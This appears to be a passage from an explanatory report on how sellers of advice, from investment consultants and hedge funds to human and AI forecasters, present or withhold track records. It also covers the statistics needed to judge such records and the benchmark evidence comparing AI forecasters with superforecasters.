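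Accuracy scores did not significantly change how often people delegated, but they helped people pick better systems. Compared with having no scores, these better choices added about 1.2 correct answers out of ten when three systems were bad, and 0.8 when six were. When nine were bad, the gain was small and not statistically significant.

The group that saw both scores could identify the good system every time and almost always avoided the bad ones. Yet they delegated only 58% of their decisions to a system that was right 90% of the time. On average, they earned 147 coins less than they would have by delegating everything, a loss of about 20%. These figures imply that they were right only about half the time on the decisions they kept, no better than flipping a coin. They still got about three more answers right out of ten than people who had the same systems but saw no scores.

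Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or distrusted AI despite the evidence. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, and 30 people is a small group.

### Too little suspicion and too little use

In the Erlei experiment, no seller decided what to reveal about the simulated AI systems, so it does not test how people interpret a seller's silence. It shows a separate problem in the full-disclosure group, where participants saw both scores but used the system too little, despite having good reason to trust it. By contrast, receivers in the secret number game thought too well of senders who were hiding something.

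Either mistake can greatly reduce accuracy. If nine out of ten systems are bad, a person who is right 55% of the time loses about 33 percentage points of accuracy by delegating to a system chosen at random. The same person forgoes 35 points by refusing to delegate to a system known to be right 90% of the time.

The two errors need different remedies. Requiring vendors to disclose their results helps buyers who misjudge what missing results mean, but does much less for buyers who see good evidence and ignore it. General warnings to distrust AI vendors could reduce the first error but make the second worse. A hospital that rejects every AI tool won't be misled by a vendor that hides bad results, but it will also go without the tools that work.

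### Would professional buyers do better?

Most subjects in the secret number game were undergraduates, who earned an average of $26.60 for the session. The participants in the AI experiment were mostly unfamiliar with the tasks and earned only small bonuses. A professional buyer of AI has more money at stake, more time, and often technical staff. The buyer can also ask the vendor for a missing result, which receivers in the secret number game could not do.

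Erlei and colleagues cite two studies of how doctors use AI advice. In one, radiologists made better decisions when the AI's signal was certain, but failed to revise their beliefs properly when it was uncertain. In the other, endoscopists combined AI advice with their own judgement rationally. The doctors in both studies used systems of verified quality, so the results provide little evidence about how well professionals choose between vendors that may be hiding something.

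Lack of feedback is probably professional buyers' biggest disadvantage. In the secret number game, people who received feedback met a silent sender only seven or eight times on average, but they learned the hidden number every time. A company that makes one major AI purchase every two years would need about 15 years to meet as many silent vendors, even if every vendor withheld something, and it would rarely find out what the withheld result was. If the system disappointed, the cause might be a weakness the vendor had concealed, poor staff training or an unusual year.

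Jin and colleagues conclude that market forces may not be enough to close the information gap unless buyers get fast and precise feedback after each transaction. Some AI products come close to this. A programmer who uses a coding assistant can often see within minutes whether the code runs, and may soon learn to distrust a vendor that publishes no test results. A hospital that buys a risk model gets much slower and noisier feedback, so it could keep giving such vendors too much credit for years.

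## What do the unpublished records of fund managers and investment advisers show?

Buyers rarely find out what a seller left out of a published record, so they cannot tell how flattering the record is. Investment is a partial exception, because regulators have collected data that fund managers and advisers never published, and researchers have compared these data with the sellers' claims. The published records are much too flattering, mostly without containing false numbers. It is less clear whether sellers who publish nothing are worse than those who publish.

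### What three consultants claimed

Investment consultants advise pension funds and other large investors on which fund managers to hire. In *Virtual Reality*, Cookson, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) studied three of the largest consultants, which together had about 60% of the UK market. The Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, had obtained each firm's recommendations from 2006 to 2015, its marketing claims, and the calculations behind them.

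On average, the consultants claimed that the products they recommended had beaten their benchmarks by 1.73% a year. A product is a strategy that a fund manager offers, such as investing in small UK companies. Cookson and colleagues found that the recommended products returned 0.20% a year less, before fees, than the other products in the same narrow category. That difference is not statistically significant, so the consultants were probably no better or worse than chance at picking managers.

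The researchers then tried to reproduce the claims by adding the consultants' methods to the calculation one at a time. The table shows the annual advantage of recommended products after each step. A dash means the consultant did not use that method.

| | Consultant 1 | Consultant 2 | Consultant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with similar products | 0.10% | −0.92% | −0.26% |
| Compared with benchmarks instead | 0.71% | 0.63% | 0.38% |
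| Also counting simulated and backfilled returns | 0.89% | 0.94% | 0.77% |
| Also forgetting products that lost their rating | 1.16% | – | – |
| Also excluding some products and categories | 1.19% | 1.35% | – |
| Consultant's claim | 1.64% | 2.49% | 1.65% |

The choice of benchmark had the largest effect. Consultants compared products with market indices, but the average product available to large investors beat its index by 0.37% a year before fees. Someone picking products at random would therefore have seemed skilled. Products the consultants had advised clients to leave beat their indices by 0.50%, about the same as the 0.45% for recommended products.

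Backfilled returns date from before a product joined the database. They can be accurate, but managers are more likely to add a product's history when it is good, so recommended products that did badly are more likely to be missing. Simulated returns are estimates of what a new product would have earned before it existed. They made up only 0.4% of the returns in the sample, compared with 42% for backfilled returns.

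Consultant 1 counted only managers that had kept its top rating for a fixed period, typically five years. If it downgraded a struggling manager after four years and nine months, that manager did not count toward the five-year result. Consultants 1 and 2 also left out some products without explanation. They included about 81% of the recommended products that were still open to investors, but only 51% of those that had since closed, merged or stopped providing data. The researchers could not show that these exclusions had a statistically significant effect by themselves.

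Together, these methods explain 54% to 71% of each consultant's gap. Much of the rest probably comes from more innocent choices, such as using another database or weighting the categories differently.

Consultant 1 exaggerated by 1.54 points, Consultant 2 by 3.41 and Consultant 3 by 1.91, so a pension fund could not rely on their claims to choose between them. Consultant 2 made the biggest claim and had the worst result against similar products, while Consultant 1 made the smallest claim and had the best result. The true order is uncertain because none of the three results differs significantly from zero, but a client still had no good reason to expect the best advice from the consultant with the highest claim.

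One consultant advertised that 88% of its recommended products had beaten their benchmarks over five years, and another advertised 76%. Cookson and colleagues found that only 52% of recommended products beat the median product in their category over five years. Even that figure excludes products that did not last five years.

The recommendations may have had some value that average returns don't capture. Recommended products strayed slightly less from their benchmarks than others did, which some pension funds want, although it isn't what the consultants advertised.

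### How much luck can do

If 1,024 people each guess ten coin flips, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will get all ten right. For investment returns, it is more useful to ask how good the best of several lucky results will look. If *N* unskilled funds have independent, normally distributed results, the best one will on average be this many standard deviations above the mean:

*E*(best of *N*) = *N* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)^(*N*−1) d*x*

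Here φ is the standard normal density, Φ is its cumulative probability, and the integral runs over all *x*. The answer is 1.54 for ten funds, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand.

In the data that Cookson and colleagues used, the gap between a typical product's return and its benchmark's had a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points a year. Averaging over two years reduces that to about 2.5 points. A company that runs ten unskilled funds for two years can expect the best one to beat its benchmark by nearly 4 points a year. Each unskilled fund has a 6% chance of doing that well, but there is a 47% chance that at least one of the ten will. The same arithmetic applies to a publisher with several investment newsletters or an AI developer that tries many models on a leaderboard.

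An investor can allow for luck without knowing how many funds the company tried. Suppose funds' true skill averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1 point a year. If a fund beat its benchmark by 4 points a year for two years, the investor should expect it to beat the benchmark by only about half a point a year in future. As long as the funds' skills are unrelated, this holds whether it was the company's only fund or the best of ten. The number of attempts matters more when an investor treats the winning fund as evidence that the company is good at running funds. Investors also need a realistic estimate of how skilled funds are in general, and they usually get it from published records, which are themselves selected.

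Fund companies run such trials in a practice called incubation, starting several mutual funds privately and later opening some of them to the public. Evans (2010), in *Mutual Fund Incubation*, found that funds in incubation beat other funds by 3.5% after adjusting for risk. They attracted more money when they opened, but their advantage then disappeared. Luck could produce an advantage of this size. In the ten-fund example, if the company opened the best three funds, they would have an average lead of about 2.7 points a year.

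The Darden School of Business's *Watch Out for Fairy Tale Returns* describes a company that incubated about a dozen funds, one of which returned 30%. The company publicised that fund heavily, and investors put in more than $2 billion. The fund's overall performance after it opened to investors was mediocre.

However, Shirley and Stark (2016), in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds*, found that many of the funds that companies opened had underperformed during incubation. These funds often had objectives that attract a lot of money anyway. An investor who learns that a fund was incubated should therefore ignore its incubation record, but has no reason to think that the fund is bad.

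### Records that change after the fact

Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment funds for institutions and wealthy people. They don't have to publish their returns, but thousands report voluntarily to commercial databases, mainly to attract investors. Because a fund can join whenever it likes and add its past returns, the databases have backfill bias.

*The Fix is In* (Jorion and Schwarz, 2017) cites a 2005 estimate by Burton Malkiel and Atanu Saha that backfilled returns, which date from before a fund joined a database, were 7.3 percentage points a year higher than returns reported after joining. A fund's average return is too high by this difference multiplied by the backfilled share of its record. For a fund with eight years of returns, two of them backfilled, that is about 1.8 points a year.

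Researchers usually try to correct for backfilling by deleting the first 12 or 24 months of every fund's record. Jorion and Schwarz found that this leaves about three quarters of the backfilled returns in place. A fixed cut removes good data from funds that backfilled nothing and too little from funds that backfilled several years. About 60% of funds had backfilled more than a year, and about 40% had backfilled more than two years.

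Earlier studies had found that small, young funds outperform. Jorion and Schwarz attribute this largely to the remaining backfill bias, since funds are small and young in the period before they join a database. They recommend deleting all data from before the date a fund joined, but one major database, TASS, stopped recording that date in 2011. Researchers' software could easily treat the blank field as meaning that the fund had backfilled nothing.

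Survivorship bias is easier to fix, and most databases have kept the records of dead funds since about 1994. But a fund that is about to fail can stop reporting before its worst months. Advisor Perspectives' *The Unspoken Truth About Hedge Funds* (2011) notes that the databases included Long-Term Capital Management's high returns from 1994 to 1997 but not its huge loss in 1998. The article also quotes a study that found 67 funds listed in one database in August 2008 had vanished by August 2010, even from the section for dead funds. The database company confirmed that funds could ask it to delete their histories.

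Funds also change returns they have already reported. *Change You Can Believe In* (2016) describes a study by Patton, Tarun Ramadorai and Michael Streatfield that compared copies of the databases saved at different times between 2007 and 2011. Of 12,128 funds, 45% had changed at least one past monthly return, and 21% had changed one by at least a full percentage point, which is more than the average monthly return of 0.62%. On average, the revisions lowered past returns, so investors who had relied on the original figures had seen too good a record.

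Institutional Investor's *Much Ado About Hedge Fund Revisions* objects that most of these changes are small and that investors expect early figures to be estimates. Early estimates could reasonably explain the quarter or so of revisions to returns less than three months old, but they are a less convincing explanation for the half that changed returns more than a year old. Funds that had never revised their returns also later outperformed those that had by about 0.3 percentage points a month. That doesn't prove the revisers were dishonest, since funds with hard-to-value assets may revise for innocent reasons and may also perform worse. It is still wise for investors to save a copy of a fund's record and check it again later.

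### Are silent hedge funds worse?

To find out whether not reporting returns is a sign of poor performance, researchers need the returns of hedge funds that never reported them. In *Out of the Dark*, Aiken, Clifford and Ellis (2013) calculated these without relying on the hedge funds themselves, by using disclosures from funds of hedge funds, which invest in other hedge funds. Funds of hedge funds that are registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have to disclose the value of each holding every quarter.

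According to CFA Institute's summary of the study (2013), the sample covered 1,445 hedge funds from 2004 to 2009, and about half of the returns were in none of five major databases. Funds in the databases had an alpha, or return beyond what their exposure to market risks would explain, of 0.72% to 1.20% a quarter. Funds that reported to none of them had an alpha of 0.05%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. On this evidence, the non-reporting funds did clearly worse than the reporting ones, but still earned about what their market risks would explain.

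Agarwal, Fos and Jiang (2012), in *Inferring Reporting-Related Biases in Hedge Fund Databases from Hedge Fund Equity Holdings*, found a much smaller difference. They estimated returns from Form 13F, on which institutions managing more than $100 million of US-listed shares and similar securities must list their holdings each quarter. Their sample had 366 hedge fund companies that had reported to a database at some point and 554 that never had. When they matched companies by size and age, the ones that had reported earned on average only 0.01 to 0.06 percentage points a month more, which was not statistically significant. In a January 2010 draft by Agarwal and colleagues, the companies that had never reported did slightly better.

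In both studies, it was a bad sign when a fund stopped reporting. In the Aiken study, funds that had left the databases returned −0.16% a quarter on average, 1.84 points less than those still reporting. Agarwal and colleagues found that companies' returns relative to the market fell by 0.28 points a month after they stopped. Of the 119 companies that gave the databases a reason for stopping, 112 gave one that suggested distress, such as liquidation.

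Agarwal and colleagues also compared performance before and after companies started to report, using 77 companies with exact starting dates. These companies beat the market by about 0.59 percentage points a month in the two years before they started reporting, and trailed it by 0.14 points a month in the two years after.

Several differences in method probably help explain why the studies disagree about funds that never report:

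- Agarwal and colleagues could see only the shares that companies owned at the end of each quarter, and not their bonds, their bets against shares or their fees. When they looked only at companies whose holdings best matched their reported returns, the median reporting company was ahead by 0.18 to 0.29 points a month on three of four risk-adjusted measures. The average differences were mostly still not significant.
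- Their results for reporting companies include the months before they started reporting and after they stopped. The poor returns that follow stopping therefore count against the reporting group.
- The Aiken sample contains only hedge funds that a registered fund of funds had chosen to hold, while the Agarwal sample leaves out companies with less than $100 million in shares. Neither represents all silent funds.

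Later evidence from a regulator suggests the opposite. Barth, Joenvaara and colleagues (2020), in *The Hedge Fund Industry is Bigger (and has Performed Better) Than You Think*, compared funds in public databases with funds that reported only to regulators, in confidence. The confidential group had much higher returns, and the difference appeared to come entirely from alpha. Edelman, Fung and Hsieh (2012), in *Empirical Characteristics of Mega Hedge Fund Firms*, studied the firms that manage more than half of the industry's assets and found that those that reported to public databases were similar to those that did not.

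Silent hedge funds are therefore not reliably worse. They are most likely a mixture of funds with nothing good to show and successful funds that don't need more clients. Silence is also the norm, since about 60% of the companies that Agarwal and colleagues could classify had never reported. As with forecasters who customarily keep their records private, an investor should lower their opinion of a silent fund only a little. But a fund that is looking for new investors can't say it doesn't need to advertise, so its silence deserves more suspicion.

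### Advisers' reasons for publishing nothing

Advisers often say that a single track record would be meaningless because every client is different. Attain, a US broker that helps clients choose managers of futures funds, makes this argument in *Does a Portfolio Track Record Matter with Managed Futures Brokers*. The firm has hundreds of clients with different goals, currencies and amounts of borrowing, and some of them overrule its advice. Attain calls the request for a standard track record "dumb" but offers to discuss the results of clients similar to the one asking.

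Attain is right that no single portfolio would represent all of its clients, but an adviser can still keep a dated list of the managers it recommends. The UK study scored consultants' recommendations by comparing each product with others in its category, even though those consultants also had clients with different needs. Showing a few similar clients is a poor substitute for such a list, because the adviser decides which clients count as similar.

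Small sellers have a better excuse than large ones for not paying for an audit. Cookson and colleagues estimate that consultants charged a client with around $1 billion in assets about 0.02% a year, or $200,000. The consultants had also already done the calculations for their marketing, so an outside check would probably have cost them little compared with the business at stake. An adviser with a few dozen families as clients may have neither the records nor the revenue for an audit.

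Fear of copying has the most evidence. Agarwal and colleagues mention Philip Goldstein, a hedge fund manager who likened his share holdings to the secret formula for Coke. They found that non-reporting companies traded less often, with annual portfolio turnover of about 76%, compared with 106% for reporting companies. A portfolio that changes slowly is easier to copy, so these companies had more to lose from disclosure. Cao, Da and colleagues (2025) studied hedge funds that later corrected the holdings they had reported on Form 13F. The pattern of returns suggests that some had deliberately misreported their holdings to hide their trades. Funds that gained more from misreporting later performed better.

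This is a good reason to hide current holdings, but a weaker reason to hide past returns, which reveal much less. A consultant has a similar reason not to give away recommendations that clients pay for, but could publish them after a few years, when they are worth little to a competitor. The consultant could also let an auditor score them in confidence. The UK study came close to such an audit by reporting the results without naming the consultants.

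Few hedge funds that stop reporting to databases say it is because they have all the money they can use. According to *Recovering Delisting Returns of Hedge Funds*, by Hodder, Jackwerth and Kolokolova, 2% of the funds that left said they had closed to new investment, while 24% said they were being liquidated.

Some sellers may keep quiet about bad news because doing so does not hurt their business. Liu, Madsen and Zhou (2025), in *Strategic (Inconsistent) Disclosures and Sophisticated Investors*, examined the descriptions of their business that US hedge fund advisers must give investors. About 40% omitted or played down risks that other public sources revealed. These funds performed worse than others but attracted as much money and charged similar management fees. It seems that even professional investors do not always draw the right conclusion from an omission.

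### What the reporting standards require

The Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS) are a voluntary code for investment managers, run by CFA Institute, a professional body. A firm that claims to comply must put every fee-paying portfolio it controls into at least one composite, a group of portfolios with the same strategy. It must keep closed portfolios in the composite's history and cannot join simulated results to real ones. It must show at least five years of results, or its whole history if that is shorter, and then build up to ten years.

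These rules make it much harder for a firm to omit losing portfolios from its record. But the firm still defines its own composites and can exclude trial portfolios that pay no fees, so incubation remains possible. Outside verification is optional, and the verifier tests the firm's procedures as a whole but does not certify each published return.

Advisers registered with the SEC have had to follow its marketing rule since November 2022. An adviser that advertises returns before fees must also show them after fees. It must also give results for one, five and ten years, except for private funds. If it shows the results of similar portfolios, it can generally leave some out only if doing so does not make the results materially better. That would limit an adviser's freedom to show only the clients with flattering results. The adviser may show hypothetical results only to an audience for whom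 they are relevant, and must explain the assumptions behind them.

But the SEC's rule does not require an adviser to advertise its performance or to have the figures audited. The rule and GIPS are both designed mainly for firms that manage money, and fit consultants less well. A consultant that only recommends managers has no portfolios to put in a GIPS composite. Under the SEC's rule, the average return of its recommended products would probably count as hypothetical. The consultant would have to explain how it calculated the figure, but it could keep the list of recommendations private, so a pension fund could not check whether the average left any out.

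## How much can a forecasting record prove, and why do forecasters withhold theirs?

Forecasters who give numerical probabilities should be easier to check than investment consultants, because anyone can compare the numbers with what happened. But telling an excellent forecaster from a good one takes hundreds of questions, and a small firm may need years to answer that many. AI systems can answer hundreds in a season, so there is now better public evidence about some AI forecasters than about many human ones.

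### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they give. The Brier score measures how close their forecasts came to the outcomes. If *p* is the probability they gave an event, and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is (*p* − *y*)², averaged over all questions. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

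Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla forecast the same 20 events, of which ten happen. Ana says 50% every time. Ben says 90% for ten events, nine of which happen, and 10% for the other ten, one of which happens. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Ana scores 0.25 and Ben 0.09. Carla sorts the events exactly as Ben does but says 100% and 0%. Each of her two mistakes adds a full point to her total, so she averages 0.10, slightly worse than Ben.

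Calibration can favour the less useful forecaster. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine 100 cardinals electing one of themselves pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to everyone else. One of the five favourites wins, so the 10% forecasts come true 20% of the time and this forecaster looks badly calibrated. The informed forecaster's Brier score is better (lower), but only slightly, at 0.0085 against 0.0099.

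### Why a record needs hundreds of questions

Differences between good forecasters are small. In October 2025, the best AI model on ForecastBench, a public test that keeps adding new questions, had a Brier score of 0.101. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, had 0.081, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*

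Suppose one forecaster really is better than another by 0.02, and both answer the same questions. On any single question, luck matters far more than skill. If the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.15, the average difference over *n* independent questions has a standard deviation of 0.15/√*n*. To have an 80% chance of detecting the advantage at the usual 5% significance level, this has to be small enough for 0.02 to be 2.8 times as large:

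*n* = (2.8 × 0.15 / 0.02)² = 441

A firm that answers 40 questions a year would need 11 years. An advantage of 0.01 would take four times as many questions to detect. With only 50 questions, the test could reliably detect only an advantage of about 0.06 or more, which is three times the gap between the best AI model and the superforecasters.

Comparing two forecasters is much harder when they answer different questions. If each forecaster's scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, and the two sets of questions are equally difficult on average, each forecaster would need to answer about 2,450 questions.

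### Easy, linked and vague questions

Someone who knows only how often a type of event happens can get an excellent Brier score by choosing rare events. If the event happens 5% of the time, always forecasting 5% scores 0.0475 on average. A claim of "a Brier score below 0.05", or of some percentage of correct calls, therefore means little unless the buyer can see the questions or compare other people's scores on them.

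A forecasting record provides less evidence when its questions are linked. In September 2024, for example, many questions about American policy in 2025 depended on who would win the presidential election. If the score differences on any two questions have a correlation of 0.01, 441 questions provide about as much evidence as 82 independent ones.

A forecaster can also exploit these links by treating one candidate's victory as certain. This gives a good chance of finishing first but risks a terrible score. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who tried to "maximize my probability of winning" instead of making each answer as accurate as possible. Contest winners are therefore likely to be overrated, and good results in several separate periods are better evidence than one victory.

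Vague forecasts may be impossible to score. CXO Advisory's *Getting Expert Advice* reports grading about 6,500 public forecasts of the US stock market, made by 68 experts from 2005 to 2012. The forecasts were right about 47% of the time, where 50% means no skill. Some experts objected that they would be right eventually but didn't know when. Others said their private newsletters were much more accurate.

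### What complete records showed

Two studies that recovered complete records of newsletters' advice found no such hidden accuracy. *Market Timing Ability and Volatility Implied in Investment Newsletters' Asset Allocation Recommendations* (Graham and Harvey, 1994) examined 237 newsletters that told readers how to divide their money between shares and cash. A data company had logged each letter's advice when it arrived in the post, and kept the records of letters that closed. Only 13 lasted from 1980 to 1992, so a study of the survivors would have missed the other 224.

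Graham and Harvey compared each newsletter with a fixed mix of shares and cash whose returns varied as much as the newsletter's. The newsletter did worse in 200 of the 237 cases. One adviser, Bob Nurock, had seven letters in the data. One earned 22.5% a year and another lost 11.8%, so he could have advertised a superb record using only true numbers. Past performance helped to predict future performance, but mainly because newsletters that had done badly continued to do badly.

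In *Performance Evaluation with Transactions Data*, Metrick (1998) studied the share recommendations of 153 newsletters over 17 years, again with no survivorship or backfill bias. He found no significant evidence of stock-picking skill overall. Some newsletters had superior records, but no more than chance would produce, and following past winners did not earn unusual returns.

Skill may be rarer in the stock market than elsewhere, because share prices already reflect what other investors know. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, tested experts on politics and economics instead. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock became interested in forecasting in the 1980s because eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about the cold war. Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers more than 80,000 probability estimates by 284 experts. On average,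 the experts were less accurate than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. In his later tournaments, however, the superforecasters stayed ahead from one year to the next, so lasting skill exists.

### Passing a test without knowing anything

Even a long, complete and well-calibrated record does not prove that a forecaster knows anything. Where the climate is stable, a forecaster can be calibrated by giving the average chance of rain every day. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that an ignorant forecaster can achieve calibration whatever the weather, even if an opponent who knows the forecaster's method chooses each day's weather to spoil the record.

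A simple version of the method uses only the forecaster's own past errors. Suppose the forecaster gives probabilities in steps of ten points, and it has rained on 46% of the days when they said 40% and on 46% of the days when they said 50%. Their 40% forecasts have been too low and their 50% forecasts too high. If it rains today, saying 50% would improve the record and saying 40% would worsen it. If it stays dry, the reverse is true.

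The forecaster chooses between 40% and 50% at random, with the odds set so that the improvements and the damage nearly cancel out on average. The opponent must choose the weather without knowing which number will come up, so cannot keep pushing the errors in one direction. A suitable pair of neighbouring numbers always exists unless some number has no error, because a forecast of 0% cannot be too high and a forecast of 100% cannot be too low. In the long run, the forecasts match the observed frequencies to within about the gap between neighbouring numbers.

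In 2003, Alvaro Sandroni extended the result to any test that judges one forecaster's probabilities against one series of outcomes. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities is almost certain to pass, an ignorant forecaster can also be almost certain to pass by using a suitable random strategy. The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature, which chooses the true probabilities. Whatever nature chooses, a forecaster who reported those probabilities would almost certainly pass. A standard theorem of game theory then implies that a single random strategy will almost certainly pass whatever the true probabilities are.

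Comparing two forecasters on the same questions avoids much of this problem. Each forecaster's score is the product of the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. Whatever strategy an ignorant forecaster uses, there is at most a 5% chance that their score will ever be 20 times that of someone who knows the true probabilities. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed in 2008 that such a comparison can identify the informed forecaster, unless the two give nearly the same forecasts. The comparison cannot show that the winner is good in absolute terms, and it fails if the ignorant forecaster can copy the informed one.

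### Tests on past events

AI developers often don't want to wait months for a live test to finish, so they use backtests. They give a model a date in the past and ask about events that came later. Since the outcomes are in, they can score thousands of forecasts in an afternoon. The danger is that the model may also know what happened, and Paleka and colleagues describe several ways this can occur:

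- **The question can reveal the answer.** Suppose a test in 2025 uses a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so nobody could have scored a "yes" yet, and the answer must be "no". At least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set and 10% in another had a similar flaw.
- **Search results can contain hints.** When the researchers searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology. It became famous only with the Covid-19 pandemic. Search engines also get the dates of some pages wrong.
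- **The model may know about events after its official cutoff date.** GPT-4o supposedly knew nothing after October 2023. When the researchers told it that its knowledge ran to November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month. It may have guessed, since newspapers had already discussed a possible meeting.

Paleka and colleagues did not prove that these leaks inflated any particular published result, but backtests and live tests gave different impressions in 2024. *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*, a paper from that year, relied on date-restricted searches. In a live tournament in the third quarter, a team of the best AI systems clearly lost to professional forecasters. The paper and the tournament used different systems and questions, so leakage may not fully explain the difference.

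A buyer can make a backtest much safer by using only events that happened after the model's release. Benchmark designers are also trying to combine backtests with live testing. *ForecastGym* (2026) is meant to run live and allow replays.

### AI against the best human forecasters

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs live tournaments in which AI bots answer some of the same questions as a team of professional forecasters. It hides the professionals' answers so that the bots cannot copy them. To score a yes-or-no question, Metaculus divides the probability the bots gave the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. The bots would score about −20 if they gave the outcome a 50% chance and the professionals gave it 61%.

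The table shows the average score of a team of top bots, as reported in *FutureEval Spring Results* and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Tournament | Bots' average score | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The spring comparison used 99 questions, and Metaculus chose the ten bots by their results on other questions, so lucky answers on these 99 could not get a bot onto the team. The 95% confidence interval for the gap ran from −4.87 to 2.37. A test that precise would reliably detect only gaps of about 5 points or more, and detecting a true gap of 1.25 would take about 1,650 questions. The result makes a gap as large as in 2025 very unlikely, but it does not prove that the teams are equal. The bots also had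 the advantage of more recent news, because they answered during the last 90 minutes of the three days that the professionals had.

Most bots are much worse than the best ones. In the summer tournament, the combined forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.08. A buyer therefore can't assume that a vendor's system matches professional forecasters just because the top ten bots do.

ForecastBench also suggests that the best AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found no statistically significant difference between several systems and superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events.

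This comparison is weaker than the one at Metaculus because the superforecasters answered in July 2024, and the newest systems face different questions. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty, but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and updated their forecasts little, although they normally discuss and revise them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in the argument, but the objection is reasonable.

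Forecasters could also copy the market, because ForecastBench shows them a recent market price for each market question. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis with published code, Dominus (2026) calculated that submitting that price unchanged would score 70.9, on a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. Superforecasters score 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without seeing the price and 68.1 with it, so most of their apparent skill came from the market.

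Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they had been shown. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. The human score on market questions is based on only 57 questions. Most likely, Cassi's system and the superforecasters both add a little information to the market price, and the data cannot show which adds more.

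By November 2026, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considered it settled that AI equalled or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions. The evidence is much weaker for conditional questions, such as how a new policy would affect crime. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on these. Alexander also says that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, he says they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems (a famous set of mathematical problems) that year.

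### What forecasters publish, and what they keep private

Metaculus publishes scores and confidence intervals for each tournament, and ForecastBench publishes enough forecasts and code for outsiders like Dominus to recalculate its results. AI forecasting companies can therefore cite a public ranking to support their capability claims. In July 2026, for instance, Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* announced that the company's previous model had ranked fourth on ForecastBench, with 67.7 points against 69.3 for the superforecasters.

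A company can still choose which ranking to advertise, and when. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but three had fallen below them by April. ForecastBench also accepts anonymous entries, so a company could enter several systems and claim only the successful ones.

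Some AI companies prefer to talk about trading profits. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports a claim by the founder of Preseen that the company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. A gambler making fair bets would have at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing that, so if the story is true, luck is unlikely to explain it unless tens of thousands of people tried. Preseen also has a record that outsiders can check. Its two bots came second and fifth out of 173 in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament.

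Preseen has a good reason to hide its current forecasts. The founder said that his AI had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi and that rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest. Publishing a forecast before betting on it would let those rivals take the profit. This reason is much weaker for old forecasts, just as it is for hedge funds' old holdings.

Client confidentiality can last longer. If a company asks how likely a merger is to be approved, the question alone may reveal its plans. The forecaster could publish its average score without the questions, but then buyers couldn't tell how hard the questions were. Good Judgment says that AI has not equalled superforecasters in its client work, but it gives no figures and says the sample is small, so outsiders should give this claim little weight. However, the company has called for an open contest in which people and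 AI systems would update public forecasts on questions from real decision-makers, and a firm with something to hide would be less likely to do that.

Privacy may make forecasts more honest. Analysts who publish their forecasts compete to become stars, which can distort what they predict. *Dynamic Incentives for Buy-Side Analysts* (Deb, Pai and Said, 2022) discusses analysts who have no public record because they advise a single investment fund, which sees all their recommendations. In the paper's model, an employer gets honest advice by sometimes keeping an analyst who was wrong or made no recommendation, so that ignorant analysts have less reason to guess.

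Long-range forecasters may have to wait years for a track record. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a 169-person tournament on threats to humanity in 2022. Three years later, the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the participants on 38 short-term questions. It found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, but with 38 questions it could reliably detect only a large difference. Nobody can yet score their forecasts for later in the century.

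None of these reasons applies to a newsletter that has sold specific monthly forecasts to the general public for ten years. If it publishes no record, the most likely explanation is that the results are poor or that nobody there wanted to check them.

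## How do AI vendors' product claims hold up when tested, and what deters false ones?

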